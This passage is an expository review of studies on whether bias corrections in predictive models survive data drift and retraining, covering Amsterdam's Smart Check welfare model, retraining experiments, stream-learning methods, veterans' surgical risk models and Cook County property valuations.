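KL(*P*, *M*), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is calculated by multiplying each feature value's share in *P* by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its share in *P* to its share in *M*, then adding up the results. Deho and colleagues treated a distance of 0.1 or more as significant, but acknowledged that there is no agreed threshold. They measured the distance separately for each group, subtracted one from the other, and averaged these differences over the six most important features. The result measures how much more one group changed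 than the other.

In the first university course, this difference was 0.15 just before the pandemic and 0.2 in 2020. But the boosted-tree model's equalized odds gap fell from 0.07 to 0.05. The difference in overall error rates between the groups changed sign, from −0.06 to 0.07, although the same group had drifted more in both periods. Deho and colleagues conclude that neither the size nor the direction of drift is correlated with the resulting unfairness.

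This is compatible with the bounds of Chen and colleagues, under which a larger shift permits a larger loss of fairness, because the actual loss can be anywhere below the bound. In the lender's group B, the change from mostly salaried to mostly self-employed applicants lowered the true positive rate from 80% to 60%. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the old and new mix is 0.43. The opposite change would have had the same distance but raised the rate from 60% to 80%. If the lender had approved both types equally often, the rate wouldn't have changed.

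The size of this shift limits the possible change to 50 points, which occurs when a model approves every good risk of one type and none of the other. The actual change depends on how differently the model treats the people who become more common and those who become rarer.

Subtracting one group's drift from the other's can also hide a problem. If salaried applicants became equally rare in both groups, the difference in drift would be zero. The true positive rate could still fall by 20 points in group B and stay the same in group A, if group A's self-employed applicants had records as long as its salaried applicants' records.

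The bounds also apply only if the data change in the assumed way. Deho and colleagues assumed that the chance of the outcome given the features stayed the same, but did not test this. That chance may well have changed for students in 2020, since the same number of logins to the university's website could mean something different once a course had moved online.

Across datasets, Deho and colleagues' results fit the idea of a ceiling. The difference in drift was at most about 0.03 in the bank data, where models showed little unfairness, and up to 0.2 in the first university course, where they showed much more. Deho and colleagues say that large drift in important features, combined with a large difference between groups, is likely to mean more unfairness. Their comparisons rule out strict proportionality, but two later periods per dataset are too few to rule out a looser relationship.

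*DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that looks at where the drift happens. It finds the kinds of people for whom a model makes unusually many errors and checks whether these errors are linked to gender or another sensitive attribute. It classes a drift as harmful if such people become noticeably more common or if a fairness measure gets worse. In the lender's case, the method would react to a rise in self-employed applicants but not to a fall.

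### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam corrected a welfare model for bias, used it on real applicants and allowed journalists to examine what happened. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the person's home. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

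The most detailed technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that wrote tests for the city to run on its own records. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The features included a person's assets and earlier benefits but not gender, nationality or age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations.

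A positive decision is bad news here, because it means an investigation. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. If *p* is the share of people who should be investigated,

false positive share = FPR × (1 − *p*)

The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. By another measure, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because 40% of the Dutch people it flagged had done nothing to warrant an investigation, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch people it flagged.

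The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

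To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, so that non-Western nationals whose cases had warranted investigation counted for less and Western ones for more. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But Dutch and non-Dutch people now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and people without children also grew; the model had already wrongly flagged parents more often.

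The city considered the model ready for a live pilot in 2023. The model's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says the pilot ran from April to July, while Lighthouse says June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more | Wrongly flagged women more |
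| Original model, test on 2021–22 applications | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch people 30% more | Wrongly flagged men 14% more |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Still wrongly flagged men more |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch people more | Wrongly flagged women 22% more |

The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with so much bias. The city estimated that it had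 spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to using its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased.

### What reversed the bias in Amsterdam?

The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women before the pilot, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. The city had reweighted by nationality and not by gender. That incomplete correction can't fully explain the reversal, because the model was the same in both tests. Something other than the model must have changed, unless the difference was due to chance.

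With 1,600 applications, the difference between women and men could well be due to chance. Suppose that half of the applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 3.3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, which could easily arise by chance. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points with a standard error of 2.4, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The number of people in each group and the number wrongly flagged would settle this, but the percentages alone don't.

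The people in the pilot differed from those in the training data. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks this difference made the model flag too many applicants and that a higher threshold could have fixed the problem. But the difference doesn't readily explain why the bias changed direction.

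The published rates for the original model imply that about 60% of non-Dutch people and 47% of Dutch people in the underlying data had the positive label. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares at these label rates, its false positive rate must have been higher for non-Dutch people, because a smaller proportion of them had a negative label. Few real applicants in either group need investigating, so the model would then have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, so a prevalence shift alone is a poor explanation. Other features of the applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023, but checking that would require individual records, which the city could not release under data protection law.

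The labels may also have changed. A false positive is a case that the model flags but a reviewer decides did not need investigating, so the measure depends on the reviewer's judgement. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The labels in the training data came from past investigations, those in the first test from experts who re-examined cases, and those in the pilot from enforcement staff. If the pilot staff were quicker to agree with a flag when the applicant was a migrant, fewer flags for migrants would have counted as wrong, and the model would have seemed biased against Dutch people. No published evidence shows that this happened. The city could have tested for it by asking the experts and the enforcement staff to judge the same applications without seeing nationality or gender.

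The published data largely rule out the correction as the sole cause and count against a simple prevalence shift. They don't show how much chance, other changes in the applicants and changes in the labels each contributed. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its later figures for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its bias report.

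### How much of the evidence comes from real change over time?

Most of these experiments do not follow a deployed model. Ding and colleagues used survey answers, which no bank or agency had influenced with its decisions. Only three of the five datasets in Deho and colleagues' comparison have dates. One contains synthetic bank data generated from real records, and the other two, from university courses, have fewer than 2,700 records in total. The last period in the course data was the first year of the pandemic, which was not a typical year.

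For Adult and COMPAS, Deho and colleagues created drift by changing the most important features by an amount based on each feature's average. They spread these changes at random across groups. As they describe it, the procedure changes people's features but not their outcomes. It therefore also changes the relationship between features and outcomes, which by definition stays the same under covariate shift. Adding earlier offences to a defendant's record without changing the outcome, for example, would resemble an error in the records more than a change in who is arrested.

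Adult is also an odd test of fairness because its data are from 1994, when 88% of Black people and 89% of women had incomes below $50,000. A model can be right about most people in these groups by predicting a low income for nearly everyone. Ding and colleagues found that an ordinary model was 85% accurate overall but 93% accurate for women. They also found that the size of the gaps and the effect of corrections changed when they moved the income threshold.

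Results from real data are also mixed. Deho and colleagues cite a 2021 study of banking data in which three fairness algorithms no longer met demographic parity a year after deployment. They also cite a 2023 study that moved uncorrected models between universities and found almost no loss of fairness. In their own data, drift sometimes narrowed a gap, as when one model in the second university course went from least to most fair. A developer who sees a gap shrink after launch can't assume the correction has started to work, because the next change in the population may widen the gap again.

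## Does retraining on every batch beat correcting once?

Almuzaini and colleagues compared correcting a model once with retraining and correcting it on every batch, using three datasets. Retraining left smaller demographic parity gaps on average, but on one dataset the retrained model's worst month was worse than that of the model corrected once. The two approaches differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why retraining helped.

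### Four regimes on three datasets

| Dataset | Records | Batches | Prediction | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School funding | 612,262 | Monthly, 2005–2013 | Whether donors will fund a teacher's project | Schools in poorer and richer areas |
| Toxic comments | 60,287 | Monthly, 2015–2017 | Whether an online comment is toxic | Gender mentioned in the comment |
| Income | 636,625 | Yearly, 2014–2018 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | White and Black people in California |

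The school data come from DonorsChoose, an American charity through which teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The income data come from the same census survey that Ding and colleagues used.

Almuzaini and colleagues always used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fitted coefficient and turns the sum into a probability. They ran the model uncorrected, corrected once by reweighing, and retrained with reweighing on a growing window. In a fourth setup, they also adjusted the retrained model's weights to a forecast of the next batch.

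The table gives the average demographic parity gap and the AUC, a measure of accuracy. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Regime | Funding: gap | AUC | Comments: gap | AUC | Income: gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.309 | 0.651 | 0.121 | 0.749 | 0.107 | 0.824 |
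| One correction | 0.153 | 0.655 | 0.096 | 0.749 | 0.079 | 0.818 |
| Retrained and corrected on every batch | 0.071 | 0.716 | 0.043 | 0.776 | 0.074 | 0.822 |
| Retrained with forecast weights | 0.064 | 0.714 | 0.027 | 0.775 | 0.058 | 0.826 |

A single correction halved the gap on school funding, from 31 points to 15, without reducing accuracy. Retraining halved it again and made the model more accurate. On toxic comments, retraining reduced the gap more than the first correction had. On income, it reduced the gap by only half a point.

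Compared with the uncorrected model, a single correction achieved 66% of the reduction that retraining did on school funding, 32% on toxic comments and 85% on income. A developer who can't keep retraining may therefore still get much of the benefit from one correction, but the share varies too much between datasets to predict for a new one.

Reweighing aims at demographic parity, but the differences in error rates shrank too. On school funding, the equal opportunity gap fell from 31.8 points without correction to 15.2 with one correction and 7.6 with retraining. The gap in false positive rates fell from 24.8 points to 10.8 and then 5.2.

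### The worst month

Almuzaini and colleagues propose three measures of how a gap behaves over *N* periods:

- Maximum bias: the largest gap in any period.
- Temporal stability: (1/*N*) × the sum of |gap in this period − gap in the previous period|. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- Maximum bias difference: the largest change from one period to the next.

For yearly gaps of 3, 3, 3 and 19 points, the maximum bias is 19, the temporal stability is 16/4 = 4, and the largest jump is 16. All three use the absolute size of the gap, so none shows when the advantage switches from one group to the other.

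They calculated these measures for the two monthly datasets, since five years of income data are too few.

| Regime | Funding: largest gap | Stability | Largest jump | Comments: largest gap | Stability | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.430 | 0.036 | 0.148 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.109 |
| One correction | 0.261 | 0.034 | 0.158 | 0.155 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Retrained and corrected on every batch | 0.349 | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.088 | 0.030 | 0.074 |
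| Retrained with forecast weights | 0.180 | 0.029 | 0.164 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.063 |

On toxic comments, the retrained model did better than the model corrected once on all three measures. On school funding it did worse on all three. Its worst monthly gap was 35 points, compared with 26 for the model corrected once, and its gap also changed more from month to month. Its average gap was smaller, at 7 points compared with 15, so a developer would have to decide whether the lower average is worth a larger gap for teachers who apply in the worst month.

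Almuzaini and colleagues don't explain the bad month. Their description of the method suggests that the static and retrained models started from the same first batch. If so, the two were identical until the first retraining, and the 35-point gap must have appeared after that.

In the fourth regime, the weights on school funding were 90% current weight and 10% forecast weight, so the forecast could reduce any weight by at most a tenth. Yet the largest gap fell from 35 points to 18, which suggests that the worst month was sensitive to small changes. Perhaps many projects scored close to the threshold that month, so a slightly different model changed many decisions. One extreme month out of about a hundred is therefore weak evidence that retraining generally makes bad months worse, but it does show that retraining and correcting every month doesn't guarantee a small gap every month.

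### Setting the weights for the next batch

A retrained model is always slightly out of date, because the lender corrects it with last month's records and uses it on next month's applicants. Almuzaini and colleagues tried to make up for this delay by forecasting the share of each combination of group and label in the next batch.

The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the share of each combination in each of the last few batches. The window was three months for school funding, five months for comments and two years for income.
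2. Average these shares. The average is the forecast for the next batch.
3. Calculate one set of reweighing weights from the current shares and another from the forecast.
4. Mix the two sets and train the model with the result.

The formula for the mix is

new weight = α × current weight + (1 − α) × forecast weight

At α = 1 this is ordinary retraining with reweighing, and at α = 0 the weights depend only on the forecast.

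Suppose half of the lender's applicants are in group B, and 40% of all applicants repay. The weight for people in group B who repaid is then 0.2 divided by their share of the batch. If that share was 10% in January, 12% in February and 14% in March, the forecast for April is the average, 12%. The current weight is 0.2 / 0.14 = 1.43 and the forecast weight is 0.2 / 0.12 = 1.67. With α at 0.9, the new weight is 1.45.

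If the trend continues, however, the share in April will be 16% and the correct weight will be 1.25, so the forecast will have moved the weight in the wrong direction. A moving average always lags behind a steady trend, and here it repeats February's figure. It works better when shares fluctuate around a stable level, because averaging removes some of the noise.

The gains may therefore come from steadier weights and not from anticipating change. Alternatively, the forecast may have made the weights more up to date. The paper defines the current weights by the newest batch but trains the model on all batches so far. If the researchers actually calculated the current weights from all those batches, the forecast, which averages the last few months, would reflect more recent data. The good result on toxic comments, where the best mix used only the forecast, fits either explanation.

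It is also uncertain how much the forecast helped, because Almuzaini and colleagues chose α using the same results they reported. For each dataset, they tried eleven values from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the smallest average demographic parity gap. The best values were 0.9 for school funding and income and 0 for toxic comments.

On toxic comments, this probably made little difference. The gap rose smoothly from 2.7 points at α = 0 to 4.3 at α = 1, and every mix that included the forecast beat ordinary retraining. On school funding, only two of the ten mixes beat ordinary retraining. Using the forecast alone gave a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 7.1 for ordinary retraining.

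On income, the gap showed no pattern as α changed. It was 9.2 points at α = 0.8, 5.8 at 0.9 and 7.4 at 1. Seven of the ten mixes left a larger gap than correcting once, so the reported improvement to 5.8 looks like luck. A better test would choose α on the earlier batches and report results on the later ones.

Even with the chosen values, the forecast didn't improve every measure. On toxic comments, the equal opportunity gap was 5.4 points with the forecast and 4.4 without it. On income, the gap in false positive rates was 2.4 points with the forecast and 0.6 without.

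### What made the retrained model fairer?

The retrained model had newer data and more data than the static model, and its weights were recalculated for each batch. Any of these three differences could have reduced the gap.

School funding averages about 5,700 projects a month. By 2013, the retrained model had learned from roughly a hundred times that many, while the static model still depended on its first batch. More data improves the correction as well as the model. If only 20 people in the first batch belong to the rarest combination of group and label, chance alone can easily change that combination's weight by a fifth, and a static model never corrects the error.

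The results fit this explanation. Retraining more than halved the gap on the two datasets with small batches and barely changed it on income, where the first year already supplied plenty of data. An average batch has about 2,500 records for toxic comments and 127,000 for income. But the results also fit the explanation that newer data matter, because incomes may have changed less over four years than online comments or school projects did. Ding and colleagues' corrected models for predicting income in the same survey stayed fair over the same years without retraining.

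A few more regimes would have separated the causes:

| Extra regime | Compared with | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Train once on many batches, then freeze | The model trained once on one batch | More data |
| Retrain and correct on the newest batch only | The model trained once on one batch | Newer data |
| Retrain on a growing window with the first batch's weights | Retraining with new weights | Repeating the correction |
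| Retrain on a growing window without correction | Retraining with new weights | Having any correction at all |

For the first two comparisons, the batches would have to be of similar size, and both models would have to be tested on the same later months.

Without these regimes, the experiment supports only the conclusion that a developer who starts with a small first batch and can collect labels every month should expect a smaller average gap from retraining and correcting than from freezing the first model. That developer might have done nearly as well by waiting a year, training once on twelve months of data and freezing that model.

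### Retraining without a correction

Ceross and Zhu compared updated and frozen models that predict employment from American census data. They measured the difference in false positive rates between white and Black people in 29 states over ten survey years or waves. Updating at fixed intervals reduced this gap by 0.69 points on average when every record counted equally, but increased it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represents. The models and their predictions were the same in both calculations. In both, the false positive rate for Black people was higher after updating, by 0.56 and 1.06 points. On these data, retraining alone changed the gap little, and whether the gap narrowed or widened depended on how the researchers weighted the records.

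Small effects of updating are also hard to detect. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, each with 1,250 people per period over ten periods, the auditor had to decide whether updating had changed the equal opportunity gap by more than half a point. With a standard method for calculating confidence intervals, 1,919 audits were inconclusive, 78 reached the right conclusion and three reached the wrong one. An alternative method gave 376 right conclusions but also 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings of a reduction.

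The comparison is difficult partly because chance inflates small gaps. Suppose a frozen model treats two groups equally and an updated model has a true gap of 5 points. In a sample, the frozen model's rates for the two groups will differ slightly by chance, and because the gap is an absolute value, a difference in either direction counts as a gap. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, Ceross and Zhu calculate that the measured increase averages only 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods doesn't remove this error, because it is in the same direction each time.

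The batches of toxic comments are small, so chance alone can produce a gap between genders. If a month had 1,250 comments about each gender and the model flagged half of them, a perfectly fair model would still show a gap of about 1.6 points on average. Some of the 2.7 points that remained under the forecast method may therefore be noise. Because noise inflates small gaps more than large ones, it probably makes the advantage of retraining over the static model look smaller than it was.

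### Correcting each chunk of a data stream

Stream-learning researchers had tested repeated correction some years earlier. In stream learning, records arrive continuously and the model is updated as their labels become known. These studies usually include a model that is updated without correction, which Almuzaini and colleagues lacked, but they don't include one that is corrected once and then frozen.

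Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi (2019), in *Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification*, split the Adult census data into chunks of 1,000 people. For each chunk, they made predictions with the current model, measured the demographic parity gap, corrected the chunk if the model had favoured men, and updated the model. They corrected chunks by reweighing or by "massaging", which swaps the labels of some people close to the decision boundary.

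Updating without correction left large gaps, even when the researchers removed gender from the features or started a new model whenever a gap appeared. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each person the majority label of the most similar people in the previous chunk. Massaging reduced its gap from 19% to 4% and lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Reweighing had no effect because this classifier does not use weights. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, remained unfair on synthetic data even after massaging.

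Iosifidis and colleagues also tested whether models should keep what they learned from earlier chunks. Decision trees were more accurate and less biased when they kept it and updated on each corrected chunk. Models that started again from the latest chunk had less data and probably forgot too much. The nearest-neighbour classifier did well using only the previous chunk, so this doesn't hold for every algorithm.

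The 2019 results suggest that the correction, not the updating, reduced the gap. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi, 2021), which involved two of the same researchers, found the opposite for the same method. It tested massaging in chunks on nine datasets, this time with decision trees that adapt to changes in the data. On all nine, massaging left a larger gap than updating the model without correction. On a set of 21,443 loans, the gap between men and women was 52 points with massaging and 6 without.

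Their explanation is that correcting within each chunk deals only with short-term discrimination, which then accumulates over the stream. They measured a cumulative gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates from the start of the stream to the present. But this gap doesn't grow just because time passes. If a lender approves 44% of group A and 40% of group B every month, the gap after a year is still 4 points, although more people have been affected. As long as the mix of groups stays about the same, the cumulative gap is an average of the monthly ones. A large cumulative gap therefore means massaging had mostly failed within the chunks.

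Changes in the population can't explain the failure on six of the datasets, because the researchers had shuffled them at random. The choice of learning algorithm is a more likely cause, given how much it mattered in 2019. The uncorrected model was an ensemble of 20 trees, so the correction may not have been the only difference between the two models.

The 2021 paper proposes a different method, FABBOO, which updates the model continuously and adjusts the threshold for the disadvantaged group. It first calculates how many more people in that group should have been approved:

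*n* = (applicants in B so far) × (approval rate in A so far) − (approvals in B so far)

If the lender has approved 44 of 100 applicants in group A and 32 of 100 in group B, *n* is 12. The method then lowers the threshold for group B enough that about 12 more of the group's recently rejected applicants who were good risks would have passed. The cumulative gap averaged 0.7 points over the nine datasets, compared with 5.2 for a version based only on the most recent 1,000 people.

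That comparison favours FABBOO because the researchers judged it by the cumulative gap, which it was built to control. A lender that favours group A by 10 points in its first year and group B by 10 points in its second can have a cumulative gap of zero, even though it treated applicants unequally in both years. On the loan data, FABBOO also had a larger gap (3.2 points) than an older method (0.3 points) that was only slightly less accurate. The older method builds a decision tree using fairness as a criterion for each new branch, but doesn't replace outdated branches.

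A useless model can also have a small gap. A lender that refuses nearly everyone, for example, treats both groups almost equally. On New York police records, the model updated without correction had a gap of less than one point, but it found only 6% of the positive cases.

*Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) compares two methods that update a model and add synthetic examples of rare cases. The first balances only positive and negative labels. The second balances the four combinations of group and label, and drops any example whose prediction would change if the person's gender were different. On the Adult data, the first method produced a demographic parity gap of 31 points, compared with 19 in the data themselves, while the second produced a gap of 20. The second method also reduced the equal opportunity gap from 12 points to 3, but lowered balanced accuracy (the average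 of accuracy on positive and negative cases) by about two points. Continual updating can therefore make a model more biased than its data if the developer improves accuracy on rare cases without considering groups.

Lammers and colleagues also shuffled their data because they found no suitable public datasets that change over time. Shuffled data can show whether a correction works when a model is updated repeatedly, but not whether the updates help the model keep up with a changing population.

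### More data or newer data?

In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the amount of training data and its age. They trained models on the most recent data, adding older years one at a time, and tested each model on the same future period. Their results bear on whether a retrained model should use a growing or a sliding window, although they didn't correct for bias.

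In simulations without distribution shift, adding older data made the models more accurate at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. With concept shift, older data could make the models less accurate. Covariate shift on its own had little effect. The models became less fair when the relationship between features and outcomes changed more for one group than another. Yao and colleagues measured unfairness as the largest difference in AUC between any two groups, which compares how well the model ranks people in each group, not how many it approves.

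They then used 12 years of records from 23 American community colleges to predict which students would stay enrolled. A change in who enrols can look like concept shift, a change in how features relate to outcomes. To separate the two, they estimated each student's chance of staying from similar students in the old and new data, then removed the part of the difference that a change in features could explain. Concept shift was again a main reason models got worse as older years were added. Fairness got worse when the data on marginalised students had changed differently from the data on their peers.

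Bilionis and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used clinical data to compare retraining on all data so far with retraining on recent batches. Ceross and Zhu report that the two approaches led to different patterns of fairness and stability.

These results qualify the advantage that Almuzaini and colleagues found for a growing window. Suppose rents rise only where group B lives, and the lender has four years of loans from before the rise and one from after it. In a growing window, about 80% of group B's records then describe a relationship between income and repayment that no longer holds, while group A's old records are still useful. Reweighing doesn't fix this, because it balances the groups' repayment rates without correcting the outdated relationship. A one-year window would remove group B's outdated records, but it would also discard four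 years of good data on group A.

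## What happened when real systems were updated over many years?

Two studies have each followed a set of predictions for about a decade, which lets us compare how gaps between groups changed between updates and at each update. One covers surgical complications among American veterans, and the other covers the home values that Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, assigns for property tax. In both, some gaps narrowed without any update, and some updates made the predictions more accurate but left a gap in place. Neither study started from a classifier corrected for bias, so they provide evidence about drift and updating but not about how long a correction lasts.

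### Three risk models for veterans' surgery

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on the 2013 records to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They tested each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees, and did not use race as a feature.

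The researchers based the models on a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons provides for surgeons and patients, but they used past records, so no surgeon acted on the predictions. Live use brings changes that this design leaves out. For example, a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center flagged about 19 patients for every one who later had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. That number rose to 136 in February 2021, when the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny report in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022).

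Each surgical model counted a patient as high-risk above a fixed threshold: a predicted risk of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. The groups' results already differed in 2013:

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations followed by the outcome | 1.1% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 points | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| True positive rate, women minus men | +8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |
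| Accuracy, Black minus white patients | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

The models were more accurate for women but did not necessarily serve them better. When an outcome is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how many healthy patients the model leaves unflagged. Pneumonia developed in 2.3% of patients. The pneumonia model flagged 72% of them and left 81% of the others unflagged, so its accuracy was 0.023 × 0.72 + 0.977 × 0.81 = 0.81. The readmission and pneumonia models raised fewer false alarms about women, but they also missed more of the women who became ill.

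The difference in true positive rates for death between men and women is very uncertain because few women died. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 22.5 percentage points in men's favour to 21.5 in women's. Even in the later data, an average quarter contained about 3,700 operations on women and fewer than 40 deaths.

### How the researchers triggered and chose updates

Davis and colleagues compared each original model with a copy that they updated when its calibration got worse. The procedure had four steps:

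1. Keep a running curve that translates each predicted risk into the rate at which the outcome currently occurs, and adjust the curve slightly as new cases arrive.
2. Measure how far the predictions are from this curve, and raise an alert if the distance has grown. An improvement raises no alert.
3. Select the recent cases that reflect the model's current performance.
4. Use a statistical test on those cases to choose between four options: keep the model, shift all the risks up or down, also stretch or compress them, or adjust them with a flexible curve. The test prefers small changes.

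This led to two recalibrations of the death model (2014 and 2018), six of the readmission model (two in 2014, one each in 2017 and 2018, and two in 2020) and four of the pneumonia model (one each in 2014 and 2016, and two in 2020). The researchers never refitted the random forests. They judged each update on all patients together, so none of the updates was meant to reduce a gap.

### Which gaps did updating close?

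Without updates, all three models lost accuracy and calibration. The readmission model changed most, as readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Recalibration restored that model's accuracy and calibration. In the other two, it stabilised calibration but did not return overall accuracy to its starting level.

The effects on the accuracy gaps were mixed:

| Outcome | Groups | Gap without updates | Effect of updating |
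|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Black and white | No drift reported | None reported |
| Readmission | Black and white | Stable | None |
| Pneumonia | Black and white | Grew | More accurate for both groups, but the gap remained |
| Death | Women and men | Grew | Grew less |
| Readmission | Women and men | Grew | Returned to near its starting size |
| Pneumonia | Women and men | Grew | No measurable effect |

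The pneumonia model lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for white ones. Since it had been slightly more accurate for Black patients in 2013, the gap probably closed at first, and then the model probably became more accurate for white patients. Someone checking halfway through could have found almost no gap just before it started to grow again.

Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating reduced some of the growth in the pneumonia gap between women and men. Their tests don't support this, because the trends with and without updating did not differ detectably (P = 0.73 to 0.75). The evidence is much stronger for readmission, where the trends did differ (P < 0.01).

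The results were different for calibration, which the researchers measured as the average distance between predicted risks and observed rates. The calibration gap between Black and white patients was mostly stable with or without updates, although it rose in 2023 for readmission and pneumonia. The gap between women and men narrowed in the original death and pneumonia models. In the pneumonia model, it narrowed because calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women.

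Updating the pneumonia model then improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the gap was wider than it would have been without updates. The readmission model showed a similar but not statistically significant tendency.

The researchers tested many combinations of outcome, group and measure without adjusting for the number of tests. They used a threshold of P < 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05 to reduce false alarms, and they call the study exploratory. The overall finding that gaps can move in either direction is therefore better supported than any single row of the table.

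### Why can one recalibration leave a gap in place?

Davis and colleagues do not explain why updating closed some gaps and not others, beyond suggesting that the much larger number of men played a part. A fuller explanation can be inferred from the mathematics of recalibration, but they did not test it.

The two simplest kinds of recalibration use the formula

log-odds of new risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of old risk

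where the log-odds of a risk *p* is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). An intercept correction changes only *a* and keeps *b* at 1, while a linear recalibration changes both. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 1, a risk of 10% becomes 6.3% and a risk of 20% becomes 13.2%. The second patient still ranks above the first, and this is true for any two patients as long as *b* is positive.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that a recalibration that keeps people in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from ties. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) notes that the same is true within a single group. So if a model separates high-risk from low-risk people better among men than among women, neither kind of recalibration will help. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, recalibrating a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy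 corrected its risk levels but did not improve its ranking of patients. The argument is weaker for updates that use a flexible curve, which could change the order if it slopes downwards somewhere.

Recalibrating a model for all patients together also fits the larger group better than the smaller one. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for some patients, and the true rate is 10% for the men but 6% for the women. If 91% of the patients are men, as in the veterans' data, the overall rate is 9.6%. Recalibration will lower the predicted risk for all of these patients to 9.6%, which is still 3.6 points too high for the women and now 0.4 points too low for the men.

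Recalibration can still change gaps that depend on a threshold. In the example with *a* = −0.5, flagging everyone with a new risk of at least 8.8% selects the same patients as flagging everyone with an old risk of at least 13.7%. The update therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold for all patients.

This may have happened with readmissions. As they became rarer, the original model probably gave risks that were too high and flagged too many people. It found more of the readmitted patients but raised more false alarms, especially about men. Recalibration reversed these effects. Accuracy recovered and the accuracy gap between women and men returned to near its starting size, but the model found a smaller share of readmitted patients than it had in 2013.

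### Cook County's frozen valuations

In Cook County, a homeowner's property tax depends on the value that the county assessor gives the home. The assessor revalues one of three regions each year, so each home normally keeps its value for three years. This is more rigid than static training, because a static model can still give a different answer when someone's features change, while a home's assessed value stays the same between revaluations even as home prices move.

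For years the county had valued cheap homes too highly relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher effective rate. The assessor had relied on separate regression models for each township and undocumented manual adjustments, then replaced them with one machine-learning model and more detailed data. The assessor introduced the new model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern and western suburbs ("the South") in 2023. Liu compared the county's values with sale prices before and after each change.

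The main measure is the price slope, which comes from fitting

ln(assessed value / sale price) = constant + slope × ln(sale price)

to homes in the same township. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio of assessed value to price. A negative slope means that cheap homes have a higher ratio. At a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for half as much as another has a ratio 38% higher. If the county values a $300,000 home correctly, it values a $150,000 home at about $206,000.

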